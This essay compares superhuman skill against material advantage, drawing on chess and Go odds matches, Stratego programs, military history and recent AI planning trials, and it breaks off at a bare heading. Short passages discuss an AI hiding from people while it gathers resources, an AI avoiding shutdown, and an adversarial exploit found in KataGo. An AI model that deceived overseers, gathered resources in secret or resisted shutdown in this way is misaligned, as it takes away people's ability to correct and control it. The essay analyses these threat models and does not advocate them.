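The blogger titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes a series of odds games against Stockfish 14, a program far stronger than any human. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated d points above an opponent will score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. A player with a 400-point lead should therefore score ten points for every one the opponent scores. titotal's rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's about 3549, so with equal armies titotal would be expected to score about one point in 1.3 million games.

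With an extra queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. With two extra bishops, titotal won two games out of four. With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed about 30 more to win one. With an extra knight, titotal had no realistic chance.

Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, which makes a full army worth 39 without the king. By that count, two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook. But a rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game. In the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and had lost most of the lead by the time the rook came into play. Force ratios have the same problem, because they count every soldier, including reserves too far away to fight.

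titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster, an opponent the amateur can't expect to beat. titotal's reply was that the amateur only needs an extra queen, because some difference in resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. In chess this must be true, since a lone king can't give checkmate, whoever moves it. But titotal's games are a poor guide to how large the difference has to be.

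Stockfish wasn't designed to play from behind. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply about as well as it would. Without a queen, every move loses against such an opponent, so it tends to pick the one that delays defeat the longest. It won't set a trap that a perfect player would see through, even if an amateur would fall for it. A human master giving odds to a weaker player keeps the position complicated and waits for a mistake. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish for this reason.

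### A program built to play from behind

Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free program that evaluates positions with a neural network, to play odds games. According to the forum post *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. They got much better results by training separate networks for particular handicaps. In training, the program starts without the relevant piece and plays against a model that imitates human players, so it learns which positions people misplay. It then steers towards those positions, even when a perfect opponent could punish it.

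Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the first queen-odds version's initial strength at about 1800 on the scale that the website Lichess uses for games of moderate length. By December 2025, a human needed to be nearly as strong as an international master (a title that usually requires a rating of 2400) to break even with its successor in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Some of that difference is due to the shorter games.

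On 29 November 2025, nineteen players met at a Jerusalem chess club to play the odds programs at classical speed, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that in 31 games without one of its rooks, the program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 71 per cent of the points. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so this score corresponds to a rating of about 2321. The program moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. Most of the humans who received a rook were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings, so the program's true rating at these odds may be higher.

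No human won with an accuracy score under 97 per cent, and some lost with scores as high as 92. Leela Chess Zero's account concludes that winning with an extra rook requires near-perfection, which is probably too strong. Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces a player's chances of winning. Someone who starts a rook ahead and keeps that lead will score highly almost automatically, because small mistakes barely reduce the chance of winning from such a strong position. The account's description of how the humans lost is more informative. They seldom made obvious blunders, but they went wrong in complicated positions that players of their strength can usually work out given enough time. After one serious mistake, a few small ones were enough to lose.

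At blitz speed the program can give a rook to much better players. Between February and December 2025 it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players alive, lost to it 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, as Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. (Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his own computers.)

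The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in classical games against its engine, a human rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600, a strong grandmaster, with an extra knight. A decade earlier, the best programs could barely hold their own without a knight against a player rated 2100. Those programs were already far better than any human with equal armies, and programs of that class mostly draw against each other, but their successors kept getting better at winning with less material, partly because they had learned what people get wrong. An AI strategist's skill might likewise seem to level off in wars between equals while it was still getting better at beating humans who outnumbered it.

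Kaufman has also estimated how much better a player has to be to give up a knight and still have an even game. titotal quotes his figures for humans. The last row adds the estimate for programs, assuming the best are rated about 3500.

| Stronger player | Weaker player who breaks even with an extra knight | Gap in rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
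| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 3500 (program) | 2600 | 900 |

Kaufman thinks a knight is worth perhaps 50 rating points between typical eight-year-olds, since either child may give away a piece at any moment. So material is worth more to better players. If armies are similar, a superhuman strategist could overcome a very large disadvantage in numbers against an incompetent enemy but only a much smaller one against a competent enemy, and ancient victories over large, badly led armies would be weak evidence about fighting a modern one. Hwang estimates that numbers mattered far more in the battles of the Second World War than in those of the seventeenth century, which fits this pattern, although much besides competence changed in between.

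### How the side with more material wins

titotal's method was to avoid gross mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30, or 30 per cent more. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, the count becomes 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more. Equal losses leave the difference between the armies unchanged but increase the ratio, which is also why attrition suits the larger army. In chess they have another benefit for the weaker player, because the stronger one needs pieces to set traps with.

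The Leela programs try to prevent this. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which the program played without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program often played for blocked positions, where a human could hardly make progress without giving back some material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, and players who were still about a piece ahead often failed to win the endgame.

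Only Jeffery Xiong, who has been rated over 2700 at blitz, won the prize. He lost more games than he won on his first day but finished ahead 20–14. He said his many earlier games against the queen-odds program had helped. Unlike an army, he could lose a dozen times and still have everything he needed for the next game.

The humans also did better when they had more time. In that challenge, the program scored over 86 per cent against strong players when they had three minutes for the whole game. Kaufman then gave them one more second per move, and the program's performance rating fell by more than a hundred points. With rook odds, the program played like someone rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in classical games, a difference of about 600 points. Its own speed hardly changed, so most of the difference must come from people playing better when they have more time to think.

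Larger handicaps reduce the program's strength quickly. Playing without both knights, it won one classical game in Jerusalem, drew three and lost one, though one draw was due to a computer crash. According to Leela Chess Zero, an established adult player rated about 2000 would probably break even at those odds. If so, the program is still a match for a strong grandmaster after giving up one knight, but only for a good club player after giving up two.

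In July 2026, the side with more material won a more surprising victory in Go. Go players place stones to surround territory, and a weaker player can receive a handicap by starting with extra stones. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a superhuman program, and won the match 2–1 after losing the first game. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. The contest was therefore less equal than PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, might suggest.

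According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin began the second game with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points of territory, and he aimed to keep that lead rather than extend it. He chose a long opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo attacked hard in the middle of the game, and at one point Shin thought he was losing, but he held on to win by 4.5 points. In the deciding game he again avoided big fights and won by 11.5 points.

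Few people had expected this. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at two stones, and that many in the Go world thought even one win would be a good result for Shin. Three games is a small sample. KataGo's training also included only a little practice at beating weaker opponents, so a program built like the Leela ones might be able to give him more than two stones.

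Shin won by protecting his lead, but a human can also win by exploiting a weakness in the program. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, repeatedly beat KataGo without a handicap, even though it was superhuman against ordinary play. He encircled groups of stones in a way that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. This gives some support to Weisiger's expectation that a military AI would have blind spots, although Pelrine needed a computer's help to find one.

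### When the pieces are hidden

Chess and Go players see the whole board. Stratego is closer to war, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and learns an enemy piece's rank only when it fights. The game can show whether hidden information protects a human from a stronger opponent, but not how much material a player's skill is worth, because both sides start with equal armies.

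In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash was competitive with expert humans at Stratego but not clearly better than the best. Guinness describes in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* how it could bluff and could weigh capturing a piece against keeping its own pieces secret. Information has value in Stratego, as pieces do, so a player who reveals his general to capture a minor piece may have made a bad trade.

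Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, went further with a program called Ataraxos. It learned by playing against itself, and a separate network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. Before each move, the program generates many possible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options against each, and adjusts its choice according to the results. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

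Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had time between games to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

This result seems to weaken the optimist's argument about unpredictable opponents. In matching pennies, a player can protect himself completely by tossing a coin. Stratego also has a mix of strategies that would at least break even on average against any opponent, but nobody can work it out in his head. The game has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and how often a player should bluff in one situation depends on how often he bluffs in others. Niemeijer could have rolled dice before every move and still used the wrong probabilities. A general has the same problem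 unless his choices are as simple as guarding one of two passes.

Records of contests between humans can understate how large an advantage is possible. Sokota and colleagues quote a leading player who says that margins at the top are razor thin because everyone has to take risks, yet Ataraxos took 85 per cent of the points from perhaps the best player ever. Someone who had studied only matches between humans could easily have concluded that luck ruled out such a result. Pessimists predict this kind of result when a machine enters a contest that had previously included only humans. The size of the advantage is less alarming, because 85 per cent corresponds to odds of between five and six to one. That is not far from what Hickman found for Napoleon's presence, and Napoleon was eventually defeated despite that advantage.

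Real-time strategy games add factories, scouting and simultaneous play. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of StarCraft II players in 2019, but it played on equal terms. Many strategy games give the computer player extra resources at the hardest settings because it plays badly, and a reader commenting on titotal's essay noted that humans reliably beat it anyway. StarCraft II's toughest built-in opponent gathers resources faster than a human can and sees the whole map, yet good players still defeat it. They can overcome a large disadvantage because they spend their resources more sensibly and because an economy that survives the early attacks can grow. In chess, by contrast, a player who starts without a rook can add pieces only by promoting a pawn.

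### From the board to the battlefield

Chess is far more sensitive to material than war is. A program that starts without a rook has 34 points of material against 39, so its opponent has about 15 per cent more. That is enough for a human rated 2400 to play an even game against a program rated about 3500, although the Elo formula predicts odds of more than 500 to 1 against the human with equal material. Hwang estimates that in the Second World War, 15 per cent more combat power raised a side's chance of winning only from 50 per cent to about 62. Ratings for humans and programs aren't exactly comparable, and piece values are rough, but the difference between chess and war is too big for these problems to matter. titotal also says that matching the advantage of a queen would take far more than 30 per cent more people.

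This doesn't mean that a superhuman strategist could overcome being outnumbered 500 to 1 in soldiers. Chess is also far more sensitive to skill than war is, because the weaker player can't win through chance events like a storm or a lost courier. To apply the result to war, we would need a way to convert a general's skill into rating points, and none exists.

What carries over from games to war depends on how the two differ, and the difference that helps a strategist most is probably the number of options. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves and can't win over the opponent's pieces. A strategist in a real war can recruit allies, as Cortés did, lie about its aims or adopt a weapon that nobody has used before, and the leaders on the other side may not all want the same thing. The larger side also has more options than in chess, such as cutting the electricity or bombing the building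 that houses the AI's computers. titotal points out that a missile aimed at those computers would be somewhat hard to defeat by thinking better than the enemy.

Errors in carrying out orders favour the larger side in a war, because it can survive more of them. Chess has no such errors. A piece always goes exactly where the player puts it, so the Leela programs can recover a lost rook through long, exact sequences that one misplaced piece could ruin. In war, orders can go badly wrong. On 16 June 1815, two days before Waterloo, conflicting orders sent a French corps of about 20,000 men marching back and forth between two battles, and it fought in neither. A strategist whose units arrive late or misread their orders would have to choose simpler plans with more margin for error. Drones that follow instructions precisely would reduce this problem, unless the enemy jammed them.

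The programs also know the rules perfectly and can practise without limit. Ataraxos trained on a simulator that processed millions of moves a second, and Sokota and colleagues say their methods suit problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) suggests that such a system could someday help with military manoeuvres. That seems reasonable for a narrow problem, like sending aircraft past known radars, but nobody can simulate a whole war accurately, because nobody knows how long a frightened battalion will hold or whether an ally will keep its promise. The Leela programs also benefited from models of human play built from enormous numbers of recorded games, and no archive of generals' decisions comes close to that size.

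Reinforcements usually help the side with more people and factories. When a Leela chess program that started a rook down wins the rook back, its human opponent can't replace the loss, and the game continues on equal terms. In a war the enemy may be able to replace its losses, as Rome did several times. An outnumbered strategist may then have to overcome the same disadvantage repeatedly, unless it can capture or disrupt what the enemy uses to replace them. It could also build up its own resources, as a StarCraft player does, if the enemy left it alone for long enough.

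A chess program gains less from its speed than a strategist in war often would, because it has to wait its turn. In Jerusalem the program had to wait while a human considered a move for ten minutes, whereas in battle neither side waits for the other. Programs do best at blitz, and a battle would be like blitz for a strategist that could plan and give orders in seconds against people who need hours to learn what has happened. Long wars are more like classical games. After its defeat at Kiev, the Soviet Union had years to raise new armies, and German tanks would still have needed fuel and roads however fast a strategist on their side had thought.

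Draws matter too, because a country defending itself may not need to win. In Jerusalem, the human players lost 18 of the 31 games they played with an extra rook, so they avoided defeat in 42 per cent. Draws were also fairly easy to get in the 2026 challenge, because the program would generally repeat moves when it was still far behind. If an attacker needs outright victory and the defender needs only to survive, the average score overstates the attacker's success. It understates the success of an AI that only has to avoid being shut down.

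Finally, chess players agree to start the game and know they are opponents, so a program missing a rook can't hide until it has acquired one. titotal's comparison is about an AI that people discover early, while they still control its electricity and computers. Another commenter on the essay objected that noticing a deceptive AI is itself a test of intelligence, and that a superhuman AI would avoid revealing itself when it was weakest. Hiding would be sensible, but the AI would have to gather resources without anyone noticing, and a single mistake could start the war while it was still at a large material disadvantage.

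## Whether the advantage would come from one strategist or from better decisions throughout a force

Unlike a chess program, which moves every piece itself, a general has to work through thousands of officers and sergeants who decide where to dig, when to open fire and whether to wait for orders. In both readings, the superhuman strategist usually replaces the general and sends plans down to them. But an AI could also help all of them at once. Studies of generals can't measure how much difference that would make, because they compare commanders while holding the rest of the army constant.

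Suppose an army's strength is the product of six things: planning, scouting, supply, artillery fire, vehicle maintenance and small-unit movement. An AI that improves the planning by 10 per cent makes the army 10 per cent stronger. If it improves all six by 10 per cent, the army becomes 77 per cent stronger, because 1.1^6 is 1.77. In the illustrative model with a at 1.5, an army with only the planning improvement wins 54 per cent of battles against an otherwise equal opponent, and an army with all six improvements wins 70 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that the six parts multiply, though better scouting may not help an army that can't move because it has run out of fuel.

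### What captains were worth

Historians have written a lot about Civil War generals and ordinary soldiers but have largely ignored the officers in between, according to Kent State University Press' *More Important Than Good Generals*. In *Frontline Leadership*, the economists Andreas Ferrara, Christian Dippel and Stephan Heblich used the records of 2.2 million Union soldiers to study one group of these officers, the captains. Each captain led a company of about a hundred men on paper and 68 on average. Early in the war, the men usually elected their captain.

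The economists counted each company's desertions in every week without fighting. From these counts they estimated how much desertion each captain prevented, allowing for factors such as company size and how many of the men came from the same county. They then tested whether these estimates predicted desertion around 19 of the war's bloodiest battles. Over the day of a battle and the two days after it, desertions rose by 4.3 per cent in companies whose captains ranked in the lower half, and by 2.5 per cent in those whose captains ranked in the upper half.

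Good captains might simply have had loyal men, so the economists also looked at companies that lost their captain in one major battle and fought the next under a new one. When the new captain was better by one standard deviation, about 7 per cent fewer men deserted on the day of the battle. This is good evidence that better captains reduced desertion. But although enemy fire may have killed captains more or less at random, the economists dropped companies whose next captain was worse, so the companies they compared were no longer a random selection.

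All of these results concern desertion, and keeping men in the ranks is far from enough to win. The average company lost only about six men to desertion in the whole war. *Frontline Leadership* includes one small test on victory, covering 119 battles. When the share of outstanding captains was one standard deviation higher, the Union's chance of winning was about 10 percentage points higher. That would be a large effect, but the model has too many inputs for so few battles. After adjustment for this, it fits worse than guessing the average every time.

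### Captains against generals

*What makes Effective Leaders?*, an earlier draft by two of the economists, Dippel and Ferrara (2023), found that captains had a bigger effect on cohesion than officers of any other rank. The Washington Post's Van Dam (2026) writes in *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that's a problem* that a captain had over three times as much influence on desertion as any general. He concludes that an army with excellent captains and mediocre generals would be several times as effective as one with bad captains and a brilliant general.

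That claim is too strong, because Dippel and Ferrara acknowledge that their measure doesn't cover strategic thinking, which is much of what an army needs from a general. A general's score wouldn't fall if he marched his men into a trap and they died there without fleeing.

Each general also commanded many companies. If he had 120, roughly a division, and a third of a captain's influence on desertion in each, his total influence would equal that of 40 captains. But *Frontline Leadership* compares the ranks by the share of variance they explain, which grows with the square of an effect. If Van Dam's figure is also a share of variance, it overstates the gap between captains and generals. A captain's influence on his company would then be about 1.7 times a general's, and the general's total influence would equal that of about 70 captains.

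Replacing one general is therefore likely to matter more than replacing one captain. But an AI could advise every captain in the army at once, so the relevant comparison is between improving all the captains and improving all the generals. Improving all the captains would have the larger effect, at least on desertion.

An AI probably couldn't do all that the good captains did, because some of it was courage. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Makes a Good Front-Line Manager* describes a 2020 version of the research, in which captains who at some point received a Medal of Honor had 12.8 per cent fewer desertions. When a captain died during a battle, his men became two-thirds more likely to desert in it. The 2025 version finds that better captains were also more likely to be killed, though this could be chance once the economists allow for similarities within a regiment or a battle. A soldier may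 stay because his captain shares the danger, which an AI adviser would not.

An AI could also help an army by identifying its good captains. The Union Army was bad at this, and its better captains were no more likely to be promoted. Nothing the economists could find in a captain's life before the war predicted how well he would do. Experience didn't help much either, since an average spell in command raised a captain's score by only about 4 per cent of a standard deviation. Yet the economists could identify good captains from records the army was already keeping. An AI could have done the same during the war without being superhuman.

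### A hundred times as effective

The differences between whole armies have been much larger than the differences between captains. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) describes a desert battle on 26 February 1991, near a map line called 73 Easting. Three American cavalry troops with 68 armoured vehicles attacked a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, in prepared positions. The leading troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter vehicles, hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes, in a sandstorm. By the end of the battle the Americans had destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire, with one man killed.

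The Lanchester equations give a rough idea of how lopsided this was. Each American vehicle was about 95 times as effective as an Iraqi one under the square law (113² divided by 68² − 67²) and 113 times as effective under the linear law. So the American soldiers were about a hundred times as effective as the Iraqis, an advantage that a general's battle plan can't create on its own. Under the square law, a force outnumbered ten to one needs an advantage that large to match its enemy.

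Better technology, the usual explanation, does not seem to account for the result by itself. The Army's tanks had thermal sights that worked in the sandstorm and guns that could destroy a tank 3,000 metres away, but Biddle points out that the US Marines, whose tanks dated from the 1960s and had neither, lost fewer tanks. At a training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newest tanks almost always lost mock battles against a skilled home team using simulated T-72s, the tank that the Republican Guard had at 73 Easting.

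The Iraqis had made serious mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and on the flat plain the piles were visible from thousands of metres away. American shells went through the sand and sometimes all the way through the tank. The Iraqis had laid hardly any mines. Their forward outposts were destroyed before they could send a warning, and nobody took their silence as a sign of attack. After weeks of air attack, many crews mistook the first explosions for another bombing and ran to their shelters, so their tanks were empty when the Americans arrived.

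Biddle concludes that skill and technology multiply each other's effects. The enemy's mistakes would have been less damaging against older weapons, and the new weapons would have achieved much less against a well-prepared enemy, since a thermal sight can't detect a tank hidden below ground level. His main evidence is that the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000 in the whole war, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in 1967, although the Israelis also had a large advantage in skill. The comparison depends on his judgment that the two advantages in skill were similar, and he admits that such differences are hard to measure.

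In *Military Power*, Biddle extends the argument to the whole twentieth century. His "modern system" is a set of methods for surviving modern firepower, such as taking cover, spreading out, moving in small groups that protect one another and keeping reserves well behind the front. An army that hasn't mastered it loses its men and equipment before it can use them, so its size on paper matters little. Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, notes that he tested the theory on three cases that seemed to favour rival theories: a German breakthrough in 1918, a failed British attempt at one in 1944 and the 1991 Gulf War.

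If Biddle is right, a badly trained army could gain far more from an AI that fixed its methods than from one that replaced its general. The gain would be smaller for an army that already fights well. Biddle finds that battles between two armies using the modern system have changed surprisingly little, even as weapons have improved. To beat such an enemy as thoroughly as the Americans beat the Republican Guard, an AI would have to find methods about as far beyond the modern system as the modern system was beyond the Guard's, and nobody knows whether such methods exist.

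### How fast an army could learn

Some of the Iraqi mistakes look easy to fix. An AI adviser with every company could tell the crews to dig their tanks in and to treat an outpost's silence as a possible sign of attack, and the crews could do both within a day. But these precautions were already known in 1991. Western armies had posted lookouts to warn of attacks since at least the First World War.

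Biddle lists reasons why armies fail to adopt the modern system, and ignorance isn't prominent among them. Defending in depth means giving up territory. Conscripts on short service leave before they have learned enough, and bureaucracies may prefer buying equipment to paying for training. Junior officers who think for themselves can threaten an authoritarian government. An AI might shorten the training, but it couldn't make a government willing to give up a border province. But a dictator who distrusts his junior officers might trust an AI he controls, which could give dictatorships a kind of skill that they have found hard to acquire.

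Studies of office workers offer some evidence of how quickly AI advice spreads through an organization. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers who solved 15 per cent more problems an hour with AI help. The least experienced gained the most. If the same held in an army, newly promoted lieutenants would benefit more than veteran officers. The paper also cites an experiment with 7,137 office workers in which active users of an AI assistant spent about two hours less a week on email, but the researchers detected no wider change in how people divided up their work. The AI in both studies was much weaker than today's.

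Stronger AI hasn't solved the problem of coordination. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives in many industries describe a few teams of two or three people becoming ten to a hundred times more productive, while their companies struggle with infighting and with fitting these teams into everyone else's work. A company that gives powerful AI to 10,000 people, he writes, "simply has 10,000 private AI accounts". An army could have a similar problem if it gave each of 10,000 platoons an excellent adviser but didn't arrange for the advisers to work together. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, also heard from executives that most companies haven't worked out what to do after giving their workers AI.

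In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect this to be true of society in general. They believe advanced AI will be transformative, but that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than how fast the technology improves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly.

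Even armies fighting for survival have taken years to change. The Union Army began the Civil War with no formal system for training its company officers or checking their competence, and improvement showed only in 1863, about two years later. The armies of the First World War took about as long to make Laffargue's kind of attack routine. A two-year delay would be tolerable in wars like those, but the 1991 Gulf War lasted six weeks.

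Kapoor and colleagues have a weaker case if the force consists of machines. Drones don't desert, and a software update could give all of them a new tactic overnight. A state that built such a force from scratch, or an AI that did so for itself, would avoid most of the delays of changing an existing army. The main limit would be how many drones it could build.

An army that relied on copies of one AI would also share that AI's mistakes. Suppose 100 captains each misjudge a certain kind of ambush one time in ten. If they err independently, about ten of them will be wrong on a given day, and the other ninety can come to their aid. If they all follow an AI that is wrong one day in ten, all 100 will be wrong on that day, and none can come to the others' aid. An enemy who discovered the flaw, as Pelrine's side discovered KataGo's, could set that ambush every day.

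### Many AIs instead of one

Patel, who hosts a podcast about technology and history, thinks that games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power, because their designers made them reward one player's strategic reasoning. Outside games, he argues, power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate and the government gives him authority. Wellington explained much of Napoleon's success similarly.

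Patel also gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. His invention gave him little power, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. So Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and he doubts that a single AI will get ahead by outthinking everybody. On this view, the greater threat would come from a country with a million capable AI engineers, clerks and quartermasters, even if none of them were a better general than Napoleon.

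This is a good objection to picturing the danger as one mind in command, but it isn't very reassuring. Copies of one AI might cooperate far more easily than human inventors and investors do. People can also acquire authority they didn't start with, as Cortés did in Mexico. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's drive and skills, but argues that training AI on economically valuable tasks such as coding does little to produce them.

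### Decisions outside the battle

Studies of battles start when two armies meet. By then, governments have already chosen which war to fight, and with which allies and weapons. Better decisions about these could matter more than anything a general does during the battle.

Choosing which wars to fight depends least on material, since a government needs no troops to decide against an invasion. Napoleon lost most of his army by invading Russia, and a superhuman adviser could have saved it by persuading him not to invade. But Armand de Caulaincourt, his former ambassador to Russia, had already advised him against it, warning him at length about the distances and the winter, and Napoleon went anyway. An AI that made its own decisions wouldn't have to persuade a ruler. Material would still limit which wars it could win, and it might not be able to avoid a war that somebody else started.

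Diplomacy lets a strategist change the force ratio instead of having to win despite it. Before Prussia fought Austria in 1866, its chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, arranged for Italy to attack Austria from the south and for France to stay out. The Italian attack forced Austria to divide its army, but a study of Prussian generalship would miss Bismarck's part in this. Material resources limit diplomacy less directly than they limit battle. A strategist can use allies' soldiers, but the allies will want something in return, and a party with no money, land or army may have little to offer except promises. The other side can also use an AI to examine those promises.

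In weapons design, an AI could do much of the thinking very quickly. Mollick mentions that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859. Unlike a proof, a weapon also needs raw materials, prototypes, tests and a factory. Los Alamos scientists had finished designing the uranium bomb by February 1945, but they had to wait until July for enough enriched uranium to complete one. The supply of material therefore limits how soon a better design matters, and sometimes whether it matters at all. Still, a few copies of a sufficiently new weapon can be decisive, as the uranium bomb was.

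Material limits constrain an AI most obviously in production, because factories need ore, electricity, machine tools and time. Getting 20 per cent more shells from the same factories wouldn't let a country outproduce an enemy ten times its size. But if output grew by 20 per cent every year, it would increase sixfold in ten years, and most of that growth could happen in peacetime. Nolan's argument about attrition, which optimists cite to show that brilliant generals don't matter much, also implies that an AI running the factories could matter a great deal.

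Cyber operations, which Weisiger considers the most plausible area for a large advantage, depend less on material than battles do. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a small group could threaten a much larger country, which it could not do with tanks. The group would still need computers to run the AI, though, and a larger country could afford more of them to find and repair its own weaknesses first. The damage may also be temporary. An army whose network fails can use radios and couriers while engineers restore it, and an attacker who wants to hold territory has to send forces there before the engineers finish.

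## What AI in military command has changed so far

AI in military headquarters today is more like a very fast staff than a general. It finds possible targets and drafts plans, while people choose among the plans and decide which wars to fight. No country has handed its strategy to an AI, so the evidence on AI in command comes from systems that do parts of a strategist's job.

### What the systems do

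NATO's main system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Staff may now use it on NATO's classified network for real missions as well as exercises. It links NATO's command systems and can run AI models from different companies. In an example from Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia*, Maven would quickly flag an elite Russian division appearing near the Estonian border. It can also point out possible weaknesses in NATO's defence plans.

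American commands were already using Maven heavily by April 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Their version draws on hundreds of data sources. In *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026), the military historian James Lacey writes that Maven made targeting five times faster, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude made it ten times faster again.

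Most of the progress so far has been on the tasks that are easiest to check, such as finding targets. The question of whether a satellite picture shows a radar has a right answer, and someone can usually check it. A plan to destroy the radar has to coordinate aircraft, fuel, routes and jamming, and an experienced officer can say whether it would work. Whether destroying the radar would bring the enemy government any closer to accepting terms is a strategic question, and people may still disagree about the answer after the war.

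### Planners against machines

Experiments comparing software with human planners go back at least to 2005, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a program called RAID. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes how a commander fought the same simulated street battle twice, several days apart, once with predictions and suggested moves from RAID and once with those of four experienced staff. He led 72 soldiers and five armoured vehicles against 60 insurgents. Five practised wargamers controlled the insurgents without knowing whether RAID or the staff was helping him.

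The commander scored higher with RAID than with the staff in 11 of 18 pairs of games. If the two had been equally good, RAID would have done at least that well about one time in four. In the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of 10.

RAID's predictions of where the enemy would go had errors half as large as the staff's on average. This big improvement in prediction led to a small improvement in the result of the battle, or possibly none. That fits the optimist reading, but the designers had told both sides where everyone was, and prediction might help more when the enemy can hide.

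The US Air Force has run a newer series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second, in 2025, human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as humans after two weeks of development.

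The third trial, in September 2025, produced a much larger gap between humans and AI. American, Canadian and British personnel took around 19 minutes to draw up plans, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of them viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools needed less than a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans passed.

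The best of several tools achieved the 97 per cent, and before the trial its developers cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written briefing into a form the software could use. The humans had to read about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and then work under deliberate time pressure. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that one participant, who had two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare, which some of the problems involved. It also reports that drafting such plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that a force can carry out.

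A commander needs only one good plan, so the gap in usefulness may be smaller than the gap between 97 and 48 per cent. If a human team drafts three plans, and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or 86 per cent, though the team still has to recognise it. "Viable" also means only that a plan could work. The evaluators did not play the plans out against an enemy trying to defeat them, so we can't tell from the trial how many more battles the better planner would win.

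The Air Force combined several of these steps in a trial in May 2026. One captain said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, though they had also had a week of practice by then (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Ohlund, the colonel in charge, told DefenseScoop that the data was still being analyzed but early trends matched the previous trials (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). The Air Force held another trial later that summer. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers the operators' workload in that trial but has no scores for AI against humans.

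### Language models in wargames

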